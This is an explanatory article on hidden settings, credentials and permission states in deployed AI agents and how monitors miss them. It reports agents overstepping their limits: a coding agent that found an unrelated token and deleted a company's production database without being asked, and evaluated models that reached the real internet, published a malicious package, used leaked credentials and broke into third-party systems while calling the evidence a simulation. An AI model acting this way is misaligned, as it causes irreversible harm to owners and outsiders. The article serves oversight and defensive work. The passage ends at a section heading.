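# Hidden configuration and permission states in deployed AI systems

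## What an agent's settings and permissions are, and when a monitor can see them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tool calls the model writes and applies rules about which calls are allowed. What an agent can do therefore also depends on the harness's settings, the passwords the agent can access and the network its machine is connected to.

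People who supervise agents mostly do it by reading records of what the agents did. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that reads these records to notice problems. The records often don't show what else an agent could have done. A hidden state is a setting or permission that changes what the system can do without changing the records that the monitor reads.

### Where one agent's state lives

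Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because Anthropic documents its settings in detail. Ten kinds of state determine what a session can do.

| State | What it decides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model does the work | The user, the project team or the organisation, which can also restrict the choice to a list |
| System prompt | The standing instructions sent with each request | Anthropic, which does not publish it; users can append to it |
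| Reasoning effort | How much reasoning the model does | The user, by a command, a flag or a settings file |
| Tool list | Which actions the model can ask for | Anthropic for built-in tools; users and project teams for plugins and external tool servers |
| Permission rules | Which calls run, which need a person's consent and which fail | The organisation, the team, the user, and the harness itself after a standing approval |
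| Approval mode | How often the harness stops to ask | The organisation, the user (even in mid-session, with a keystroke) or a program that drives the agent |
| Credentials | Which accounts and services the agent can act on | Whoever issues or revokes them, and whoever leaves them where the agent can read them |
| Sandbox | What a command can reach from its isolated environment | The user or the organisation, through settings |
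| Network policy | Which hosts the machine can contact | Whoever administers the machine or the cloud environment |
| Logging settings | What the monitor gets to read | The organisation, and developers wherever the organisation has not locked them |

Some settings and permissions bind the agent, while others only influence it. A permission rule is binding because the harness checks each call against the rule before running anything. Anthropic explains that instructions in the system prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. If an agent's prompt forbids refunds but its credentials permit them, the agent can still issue a refund.

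Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks five sources of Claude Code settings, from highest to lowest priority: managed settings, which an organisation's owners can edit in Anthropic's admin console; settings passed on the command line; a user's personal file for one project; the file that the project team shares; and the user's general file. If two sources set the same single-value setting, the higher-ranked source applies. For lists such as permission rules, Claude Code merges the entries from all the files. It then tests deny rules first, rules that require asking second and allow rules last. Environment variables are outside the ranking, and whether one overrides a settings file depends on the key.

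The declared setting, which is what a file, prompt, policy or person says the configuration is, can differ from the setting in force, which is what the running system applies. For example, if a team's shared Claude Code settings file names one model and a developer's personal file names a stronger one, the personal file takes precedence. Claude Code keeps the personal file out of version control, so a colleague who reviews the repository sees the declared model but can't tell which model ran. Claude Code's status command lists the settings files that a session loaded, but not which file supplied each value.

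Settings can also change without anyone setting out to change them. When a developer answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness writes a new allow rule into the personal project file, and the rule carries over to later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of lasting state, counts permissions, credentials and audit records as part of an agent's state alongside its memory. One of its examples is a stored credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. The 435 works coded for the survey include more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how anyone governs it.

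The last item in the table determines how much a monitor can see of the other nine. An organisation can lock the address Claude Code sends its logs to, but Anthropic warns that developers can still turn off a stream of logs unless the organisation locks that setting too.

### Four kinds of record

The transcript records a run's prompts, the model's written reasoning, tool calls and results. It is the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but incomplete evidence of how it was configured. Many harnesses also export a separate stream of events about the same run. Claude Code's stream gives the model and the effort level for each request and, since version 2.1.301, the approval mode in which the harness checked each call. It includes the system prompt and the full tool list only if someone opts in to more detailed logging. Each decision to allow or refuse a call is labelled with its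 source, but the label "config" covers the team's settings, the user's own rules, the organisation's policy, the approval mode and several other things. No field on that event identifies the rule that refused a call. Another event reported whether the sandbox was on, until Anthropic stopped sending it in version 2.1.312.

An audit log comes from a service the agent uses, such as a database or mail provider, and lists who accessed or changed what, and when. It is good evidence about credentials in use because the agent normally has no part in writing it. A credential is often a token, a secret string that lets its holder use the service. Each token has a scope, the set of operations it authorises. If the log shows only reads made with a token, a monitor can tell that the scope includes reading, but not whether it also includes deletion, unless the service records the scope with each entry.

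Network logs list the hosts that a machine contacted and the connections that a firewall or proxy blocked. They provide evidence about the network policy and part of the sandbox, but only for routes that some program tried. Because the content of most traffic is encrypted, network logs rarely show whether a query read a row or deleted it.

Operating-system logs cover processes, file accesses and the user accounts behind them. One tool call in a transcript may run a script that launches twenty more programs, and these logs may be the only record of them. The logs can also record a process opening a credentials file. They contain little about the system prompt, the effort level or the approval mode, and nothing about work that a remote service does for the agent.

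Companies have other tools that look at configuration directly. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe three in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws): identity systems hold permissions, secret scanners find credentials, and the agent's own platform holds the approval settings. They complain that nothing joins these views together. All three work for a company that builds security products for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in the complaint, but their underlying point holds for all four kinds of record above. Log entries describe events, so a permission can stay in place for months without producing a log entry.

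### When a difference is hidden

The idea can be made exact. Write *s* for the agent's configuration, *h* for everything that has come in from outside so far (instructions, enquiries, replies from other systems), *R*(*s*, *h*) for the records that a particular monitor then has, and *E*(*s*) for the set of effects that the configuration permits. Two configurations *s*₁ and *s*₂ are indistinguishable to that monitor if

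*R*(*s*₁, *h*) = *R*(*s*₂, *h*).

The difference between them is hidden if, in addition,

*E*(*s*₁) ≠ *E*(*s*₂).

Models generate text partly at random, so two runs seldom produce identical text even with the same settings. The workable version of the first condition is therefore that both configurations make the observed records equally probable.

By this definition, a state is hidden from a particular observer at a particular time. A token's scope may be hidden from someone who reads transcripts but visible to the administrator who issued the token, and the transcript reader may discover it later. *E*(*s*) corresponds to what is usually called effective access, which is everything the agent can cause given its tools, credentials, network routes and the blocks that work.

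A long clean record can reveal little about what an agent is permitted to do. In an invented example, a shop runs two customer-service agents with the same model, system prompt and tool for querying the orders database. One agent's token can only read orders, while the other's, through an oversight, can read and write them. The logs omit the tokens, as they should, and the database's audit log does not record their scopes. Over some weeks, each agent answers the same 1,000 enquiries about where a parcel is, all of which require reading the database but not writing to it. The two agents' transcripts, audit logs, network logs and operating-system logs therefore contain no differences that would show which agent can write.

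Say the monitor began with a suspicion of 10 per cent that a given agent had the write token. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how probable the records are under each hypothesis:

posterior odds = (1/9) × P(records | write token) / P(records | read-only token) = (1/9) × 1.

The suspicion is still 10 per cent after 1,000 enquiries, and it would be 10 per cent after a million more of the same kind, so a long quiet record provides no reassurance on this question.

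Then enquiry 1,001 arrives, from a customer who wants to change their delivery address. Both agents try to update the record, but the database rejects the first agent's change and accepts the second's. The monitor's records of the two agents now differ, but it learns of the second agent's permission only after the agent has used it. How long this takes depends on how often an enquiry requires the permission. If one enquiry in 500 does, the chance that 1,000 enquiries pass without one is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 per cent. If the difference shows only when a malicious message arrives, and one enquiry in 100,000 is malicious, the chance is 99 per cent. Differences that matter only in rare circumstances stay hidden longest, and those are often the circumstances people worry about.

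The monitor can learn what the token permits without waiting for the customer. The token issuer's records would show this, as would an audit log that recorded the token's scope at each access. Another way is to run a probe, a harmless attempt at the forbidden action, such as writing to a dummy order.

The definition includes many trivial cases. A write token for a table of lunch menus counts as much as one for payroll. Salomon and colleagues are more selective, counting a gap in visibility as a vulnerability only if the agent holds consequential authority and the missing evidence materially hampers the people who must govern it. That seems the right filter for deciding what to fix, though they concede that deciding what is "consequential" takes judgement.

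### Older versions of the problem

Engineers studied similar problems well before language models. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is observable if any two different starting states produce outputs that an observer can tell apart. The engineering association IEEE dates the concept to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1960. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) examined how much of a system can be reconstructed from its inputs and outputs. He divided the state into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect it and whether it affects the outputs. For a system that starts at rest, the relation between inputs and outputs identifies only the part that the inputs can affect and that also affects the outputs.

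One of Kalman's examples is a small circuit with a coil and a capacitor, in matched proportions. Let *x*₁ be the magnetic flux in the coil, *x*₂ the charge on the capacitor, *u* the voltage that someone applies and *y* the current that flows in. With *a* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 and *b* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2, and *L* for the coil's inductance, the equations reduce to

d*a*/d*t* = −*a*/*L* + *u*,  d*b*/d*t* = −*b*/*L*,  *y* = 2*b*/*L* + *u*.

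If the circuit starts at rest, *b* stays at zero and the current equals the voltage. The voltage changes *a*, but *a* does not affect the current, so someone who measured only voltage and current would mistake the circuit for a plain resistor. Kalman calls a quantity like *a* controllable but unobservable. A token's scope is similar when an administrator can change it but a monitor cannot see it.

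The analogy is limited. Kalman's theorems cover linear systems, and he wrote that nothing was known about the nonlinear case. Observability in a linear system also does not depend on the inputs, so *a* stays hidden whatever voltage anyone applies, whereas the first write reveals a write token. A theorem by E. F. Moore about finite automata (abstract machines with a fixed number of states), which Kalman presents as the counterpart of his own, is a closer match. Moore's indistinguishable machines are those that no single experiment can separate. An experiment would easily separate the two customer-service agents, but nobody runs it because the customers choose the enquiries and the monitor only watches.

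Research on server software explains why such a state can lie dormant for so long. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studied latent configuration errors, which are wrong values in settings that a program neither uses nor checks during normal operation. In one case, the web proxy Squid had a setting that pointed to a nonexistent program, which it needed only when rotating its log files. Squid ran for days before the error surfaced, then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours. At one large storage company, latent errors made up a little under half of customers' configuration problems and 75 per cent of the severe ones. Xu and colleagues also read the source code of six established systems, concentrating on reliability and recovery settings. Depending on the system, between 4.7 and 38.6 per cent of these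 settings had no early check that would catch every error.

Their tool catches errors early by extracting the code that will eventually use each setting and running it, with side effects removed, when the program starts. It caught over three-quarters of 58 real errors. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* that checking values in isolation has limits, because a valid-looking change can still make code fail or violate an unwritten constraint.

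The method is also harder to apply to agents' permissions. The tool detects latent configuration errors by the crashes or error codes they produce when used, but an over-broad token works without error. A startup check that tried the token would report success, and unless someone had stated that the token was supposed to be read-only, the check would have nothing to compare that result with. The method carries over better to broken restrictions, because a deny rule with a typo fails to block what it was written to block.

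Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, say a gray failure occurs when at least one application detects that a system is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports it healthy. They drew on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one type of incident, a faulty driver cut virtual machines off from the network. The failure-detection manager worked as designed, but it received the machines' regular "alive" signals through a local channel that did not use the network. It therefore kept counting them as healthy, and no recovery began until a user complained.

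Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health instead of one, sending test traffic that imitates what applications do, and pooling observations from many components, since each has only a partial view. They doubt that the gap can be closed entirely, because a provider cannot track what every customer's application experiences, and too much test traffic can burden a system that is already struggling. These recommendations and limits apply fairly directly to agents. However, a gray failure affects users, who may report it, whereas the customers of the agent with the write token get prompt and correct answers, so its excess permission is not a failure from their point of view. Gray failure better describes an agent with too little access, whose requests keep being refused while its dashboard shows it as healthy.

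### States in plain view that nobody reads

Squid's bad setting was in a text file, and anyone could have opened the file and looked for the program it named. Agents have many states like this, which are recorded but not checked. It is useful to distinguish them from hidden states because the remedies differ. More logging doesn't help when nobody reads the existing records. A hidden state needs a new record or a probe, whereas a recorded state that nobody checks needs an alert, a scheduled comparison or a person assigned to check it.

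In Claude Code, for example, an interactive session opens with a warning if a settings file contains a malformed permission rule. An unattended run shows no dialog, skips the bad rule and keeps the rest of the file. Running the diagnostic command `claude doctor` afterwards shows the details, but a team that schedules its agents overnight may have no reason to run it, so the rule could be missing from every run for a month without anyone noticing.

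A monitor has a harder task when the evidence is spread across separate records. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who had turned off approval for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that reached a production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild, and no production data was lost. Each part of the problem was visible somewhere, with the approval setting in the agent's configuration and the deletions in the database's query log. But no single setting created the exposure, and none of the controls would have distinguished a scratch table from a vital one.

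The account is anonymous and its records are confidential, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. For such cases, Salomon and colleagues propose a single record that links the pieces, names an owner and stays open after individual alerts are closed. Fixing the exposure would mean making access to production read-only by default and requiring separate authorisation before any agent can alter or delete a table there. Someone would then retest all three developers' configurations before closing the record.

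## How agents come to hold more access than anyone has recorded

As with the three developers' agents, an agent's effective access comes from its settings, credentials and connections combined, so people who have checked each one separately can still be wrong about the total.

### How the parts combine

An agent can cause an effect, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, if some tool can issue the operation, some credential within the agent's reach authorises it, some network route leads to the target, and no enforced control blocks it. Let *T* be the agent's tools, *C* the credentials it holds or can find, and *N* the network routes open to it. The set *E*(*s*) from the definition of a hidden state is then

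An agent can take an action if one of its tools can issue it, one of its credentials authorises it, one of its network routes reaches the target, and no enforced control blocks it along that path. The agent's effective access is the set of all such actions.

An operation that needs no credential or no network, such as deleting a local file, meets those conditions automatically. A control is enforced only if it would stop the call, so an instruction in the system prompt doesn't count. A rule that makes the harness ask for consent is a borderline case, because the agent can't produce the effect alone but still can if a person clicks "yes" out of habit.

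Adding one tool can give an agent access to many operations, because the agent can use the tool with credentials it could already read. In a hypothetical example, an agent can read files and update a calendar, and its machine stores five tokens for other services, each of which authorises 20 operations. The agent can read the tokens but has no tool that can use them, so it cannot perform those 100 operations. Someone then adds a tool that sends arbitrary web requests so that the agent can look things up. If the network allows the requests and nothing else blocks them, the agent can now perform all 100 operations, but the change log records only one new tool.

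If an effect requires a credential, an agent can't cause it after losing every credential that authorises it, whatever tools the agent has. A block, by contrast, prevents an effect only if it covers every way to cause it, and a general-purpose tool such as a command line provides a great many ways.

An agent's effective access can also differ from what anyone meant to allow. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the effects that its user and organisation have authorised. The excess is the set of effects that are possible but unauthorised. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to examine these effects alongside the agent's observed behaviour.

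### A token for web domains

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

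By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway. To do so, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API (the interface programs use to give Railway instructions), including deleting volumes. One request deleted the production database and the backups attached to it in nine seconds. Crane wrote that Railway had given no warning of the token's wider authority when he created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

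| Condition | What people had set up or assumed | What was in force |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can issue the operation | The agent was working on staging | Its command line could send a request to any service |
| A credential authorises it | The token was for managing web domains | The token authorised everything in the account |
| A route reaches the target | Crane mentions no restriction | The agent's machine could contact Railway's API |
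| No enforced control blocks it | Prompt rules warned against destructive commands, and Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours | Prompt rules block nothing, and the API deleted at once |

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, particularly when it is answering an accusation. The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, but that rule named destructive commands in git, the version-control program, and did not mention hosting.

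Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied to Crane that such a deletion "shouldn't be possible", so even he seems to have misjudged what his company's API allowed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still working from a three-month-old backup and didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway then restored the data. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that both men confirmed this and that it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay on deletions.

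The agent acted without being asked, but the deletion had been within its effective access since someone saved the token where the agent could read it. A faulty script on the same machine could have sent the same request.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority and that narrower ones did not exist. In Railway's blog reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover one workspace (a team's collection of projects) or one project, as well as the account-wide kind that PocketOS had. Abdelwahab concedes that the creation page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the job needed. Crane was wrong about the narrower tokens, but a version of the complaint still holds, because a guide to credentials that Railway published later still divides API tokens by where they apply, not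 by which operations they allow. A token for staging alone should have protected production, but the guide lists no token that could change production's domains without also being able to delete its volumes.

Railway has since made its API hold deletions for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. The agent's effective access still includes deletion, but someone now has two days to reverse it. The same remedy wouldn't help with an agent that sent customer records to the wrong person, because nobody can recall a copy. Crane wanted to go further and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would stop more accidents, but it would also stop unattended deployment scripts, which Abdelwahab notes rely on the API carrying out whatever an authenticated caller requests.

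### Why no settings page shows the result

Information about PocketOS's exposure was split among several parties. Railway knew the token's scope but could not know that a copy was in a file on a customer's machine. Cursor's settings could list the agent's tools, but not what Railway would let the agent do with a token it happened to find. Building a page that showed effective access would require combining every service's records with the contents of every readable file, then determining which blocks actually work. The page would also need updating whenever any of these changed.

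A service's own list of who can access a project can mislead administrators by omitting tokens that also have access. Railway's *Access groups*, a documentation page for a feature that limits which team members can open which projects, describes a tab that shows everyone who can access a project. The tab lists people but not workspace tokens. A workspace token acts for the workspace rather than for a person, so it belongs to no group, and it reaches every project in the workspace whether or not access groups are turned on. Railway tells administrators to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access and to review existing tokens separately.

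The name of a mode can be just as poor a guide to an agent's access. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For 13 configurations of three coding agents, they worked out which outcomes each configuration could bring about and the smallest number of parties that had to take part. A party could be the agent, its user or a second model that reviews requests.

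Two of the agents have a mode called Plan. In OpenCode, Plan restricts the agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the command line, which can also edit files. The agent could therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan as in Build, the ordinary working mode, all without anyone's approval. In Google's Gemini CLI, Plan removes the command line, which provides most of the outcomes, and the count fell from 552 to 76.

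Full Access mode in OpenAI's Codex made all 599 outcomes possible, but the modes with approvals already allowed 597 of them. In the approval modes, 279 of those 597 needed a reviewer's agreement, while none did under Full Access. The average number of parties per outcome fell from 1.467 to 1. Switching to Full Access therefore removes a check on the agent but barely extends what the agent can do.

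These counts measure what is possible under fixed test conditions, not what agents tend to do. They weight every outcome equally, and they treat a reviewer who approves everything the same as one who reads each request. Still, the method is a sound way to test whether a mode's name matches its effects, and vendors could publish such counts with each release.

### Exposures that outlast the incident

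Salomon and colleagues propose calling a standing excess of this kind an "agentic posture vulnerability". "Posture" means the lasting arrangement of settings, credentials and controls around an agent. Their definition has four conditions. The arrangement must persist beyond a single event, and it must apply to a kind of task that people approve or routinely expect. The agent must be able to cause a consequential effect. That effect must go beyond the agent's mandate, bypass a check that should come before it, or leave too little evidence for anyone to attribute and reconstruct it.

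PocketOS met all four conditions before anything went wrong. The token stayed on disk, work on staging was routine, the agent could delete production data, and nobody had asked it to. Salomon and colleagues describe six recurring, overlapping patterns and suggest a limit for each.

| Pattern | What has gone wrong | A proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | Approval settings are too loose for the systems within reach | Restrict high-impact actions |
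| Unreviewed installed capability | Plugins or tool servers add access that nobody approved | Keep a list of permitted additions |
| Over-broad connector authority | A connection to a service allows writing or administration that the task doesn't need | Restrict write operations |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read credentials that are too broad or last too long | Issue short-lived credentials for one task |
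| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can act where no adequate record exists | Block execution paths that nobody monitors |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | Ordinary development work can reach production | Use separate identities, read-only by default |

The distinction between an exposure and an event matters most when the event is harmless. In the vignette of three developers, the two table deletions were consistent with the work being done, so the organisation had no reason to treat them as incidents. Closing the alerts left the approval settings and credentials unchanged, and the next debugging task could have led to the deletion of a different table.

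The mandate is the difficult part of the definition. It corresponds to *A*, the set of authorised effects, which few organisations have written down. Salomon and colleagues would assemble it from instructions, tickets, policies and approved exceptions, then ask whether this evidence supports an effect, contradicts it or leaves the matter unknown. A person would review each unknown, which would not count as a violation. That is sensible, but a team with sparse tickets and vague policies could find nearly everything unknown. No one has shown that the approach works. Salomon and colleagues present the expected benefits as hypotheses to test, including fewer repeat exposures than in teams that handle only alerts.

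The three developers' case can't show how common such exposures are. Surveys give a rough idea, though most of the companies behind them sell remedies. 1Password, which is building a system for issuing credentials to agents, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they had not been approved to access. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comments from Illumio, which sells breach-containment software. Of those surveyed, 84 per cent said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent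 may do as one of their two main controls.

Respondents can report excess access only if they have found out about it, which would make four in ten an underestimate. But a sponsor with a product to sell has reason to word its questions to get a high figure. The gap between 84 and 49 per cent is more informative, since the same people answered both questions.

### How access drifts

PocketOS's token was too broad from the day Crane made it. In other cases, an agent's access fits the job at first but gradually stops fitting. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) call this authority drift and point out that it can happen while the model, the application's code and its list of software components all appear unchanged.

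Agents inherit some of this access from the people who build them. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets office staff build agents with little or no programming, and the person who builds one (the "maker") can have it run under their own login. Microsoft explains that everyone who uses the agent then inherits the maker's permissions. A junior employee could ask the agent for a file that only the maker may open, and the request would reach the file store as the maker's. Makers often choose this setting for convenience while testing, then publish the agent without changing it. Running agents on borrowed identities seems widespread. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. The rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from people, which also makes it harder to tell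 afterwards who did what.

Agents also keep access after the task it was for has ended. In the 1Password survey, 40 per cent of developers said they give agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Microsoft lists agents that nobody has used for weeks but anyone can still call, and agents whose owners have left the company. Zhou and Zhang describe leftovers other than credentials: a message that waits in a queue after someone withdraws approval for it, a delegated agent that keeps working after the parent agent has changed its plan, and a stored result that stays available after the agent loses access to the source.

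An agent's access can also widen when somebody adds a tool that lets it do more with credentials it already has, as with the web-request tool above. In Copilot Studio, a frequent cause is tool servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Microsoft has seen makers copy these servers from one agent to another and leave them active after they are no longer needed. Access can widen even if nobody changes the agent. A Railway workspace token gives access to every project in the workspace, so when a team adds a payroll project, any agent with the token can access that too.

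One remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the real credential and carries out only requests that match what the user approved. The agent could then search every file on the machine without finding a usable credential, unless someone had left another copy there. Other systems give the agent a token that it can narrow but never widen when it passes work to another agent. This stops access from growing with each handoff, but the initial scope must still be right, and some of these systems let a model choose it.

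Expiry and revocation remove leftover permissions, although revoking a permission doesn't always end the access at once. Railway cancels a deleted API token immediately, but if a user withdraws an outside application's permission, the tokens already issued to it can keep working for up to an hour. If an agent holds the same access through several independent grants, withdrawing one leaves the others in place. The administrator sees a successful revocation even though the agent's access hasn't changed, so a probe is needed to confirm that the access is gone.

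### What inventories catch and miss

Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* describes Agent Baseline, a draft standard from the software companies Docker, Snyk and Keycard, which sell tools in this area. The standard would have organisations maintain an accurate record of every agent's components and effective access. But a record made at approval soon goes out of date, so the more useful inventories compare versions. Campbell, in *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, argues that existing governance assumes an agent still runs with the tools, data sources and delegated powers it had when someone approved it.

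Software makers already publish bills of materials, which list the components in a program so that customers can check them for known flaws. AgentRiskBOM, by Dutta and Moharir, extends the idea to what an agent is allowed to do. Its file has fields for the agent's tools and their side effects, the scope of its credentials, the actions that need approval, what the agent remembers, and which logs exist. A program compares the file before and after a change and flags any increase in authority, so a team can hold the release for review.

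To test the comparison, Dutta and Moharir wrote files for 13 open-source agents and made up to three random changes to each file, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. The program detected all 33 changes and classified each correctly. This was an easy test, because they made the changes directly in the files, and a program can easily find differences between two structured files. The result shows that the format can record those changes, but not that a file matches the agent it describes. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

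They also score each agent's risk. A second scoring formula they tried ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.73) but gave an agent the same label as the first, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46 per cent of the time. They recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not as a certificate.

PocketOS would have been a hard case for this kind of inventory. Crane believed the token managed domains, so an honest entry would have listed its scope as domains. Comparing two versions would have found nothing, because the token's authority didn't change between its creation and the deletion. Taking the scope from Railway's records instead of from memory would have exposed the problem, as long as someone knew the token existed.

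Microsoft's checks for Copilot Studio avoid some of this because they read the platform's own configuration. In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes, with ready-made searches that find them across an organisation. The mistakes include agents that run on a maker's login, unused connections, and agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. Copilot Studio also warns the maker, during design and again at publication, about three of the ten: sharing an agent too broadly, letting people use it without signing in, and running it on the maker's login. The maker can publish anyway unless an administrator has set a policy that forbids it.

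A warning at publication also can't cover access the maker gains later. If a maker moves to the finance department and gains access to payroll, an agent that runs on the maker's login gains it too, without being republished. The search for agents on a maker's login would list that agent, but its entry would look the same before and after the move.

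## Test environments wrongly described as cut off from the internet

People at PocketOS misunderstood the scope of a token. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, people mistakenly thought a test environment was cut off from the internet and said so in the agent's instructions.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures the model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve secret text, the flag. Irregular, which builds such tests for several AI developers, supplied the environments discussed here. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was told in each exercise's prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were actually connected to the open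 internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

If a model never tried to connect to the internet, its transcript looked the same as one from an environment without access. Anyone who checked the transcript for the network setting would have found only the prompt's description of the network as closed, not the setting actually in force. Anthropic concedes that a more thorough reading of transcripts or network logs could have revealed the actual setting, so it was partly hidden and partly recorded but unchecked.

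Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests how the misunderstanding could have arisen. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within 48 to 72 hours, and varies the parameters between experiments. It considers controlled internet access necessary for some tests because real attackers use the internet. An open connection was therefore legitimate in some exercises and a mistake in others. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's setup and assumptions with customers. Semafor reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests, so Anthropic was not the only customer affected.

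### One mechanism in four tests

In each incident, the model either got stuck on its assigned target or chose a plan that needed something outside that target. It then found a way onto the internet and treated what it encountered there as part of the exercise.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | How it explained what it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable | The machines belonged to the exercise |
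| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag on the target | A real company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a public software registry | The internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines were other contestants' targets |

The models did real damage. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in less than an hour. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 each broke into third-party systems, and Opus 4.6 read one person's private information. Anthropic tried to contact the first three organisations and reached two, neither of which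 had noticed anything.

The Opus 4.6 run had internet access although its declared settings said it had none, and its declared option to give up was also broken. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and used the command for giving up, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

### From the prompt into the reasoning

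When a model has accepted that it has no internet access and a website responds, it could conclude that the prompt is wrong or that the internet it sees is a realistic simulation. Mythos 5 concluded that it was a simulation. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The certificates and the date were both real. When security scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

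A calculation with invented numbers shows how much of this a false statement can excuse. Suppose the prompt leaves a model 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, or odds of 999 to 1. If it then sees something 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, so the model can still justifiably put the chance of a simulation at 91 per cent. A second independent clue of the same strength lowers the chance to 9 per cent, and a third to 0.1 per cent. Real clues are not fully independent, because a careful simulation would fake many of them together. Even so, Mythos 5 carried on for more than 1,800 actions after it first reached the internet.

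In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic measured how Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence about whether the system was real. It showed each tool result from the run, without context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and ignored the question in the rest. The research model was less one-sided, labelling 31 per cent of its evidence as real, compared with 66 per cent when a separate copy saw each piece alone. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether its internet was real.

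These gaps are good evidence that context distorted the models' judgement, but they don't isolate the cause. The separate copies lacked both the history of the run and the prompt containing the false statement. None of the experiments in the assessment reran an incident without that statement, so how much it contributed is uncertain. Training may also have contributed. Anthropic points out that much of its training takes place in simulated environments, which may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

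Opus 4.7 started from the same point but made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real and wrote about "real app users", but it assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise network was a permitted target, particularly a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Irregular had invented the name and missed the real domain in its background check. The model's assumption would have been reasonable in a properly sealed environment, where any machine it could reach would have been put there on purpose.

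### From the reasoning into the monitor

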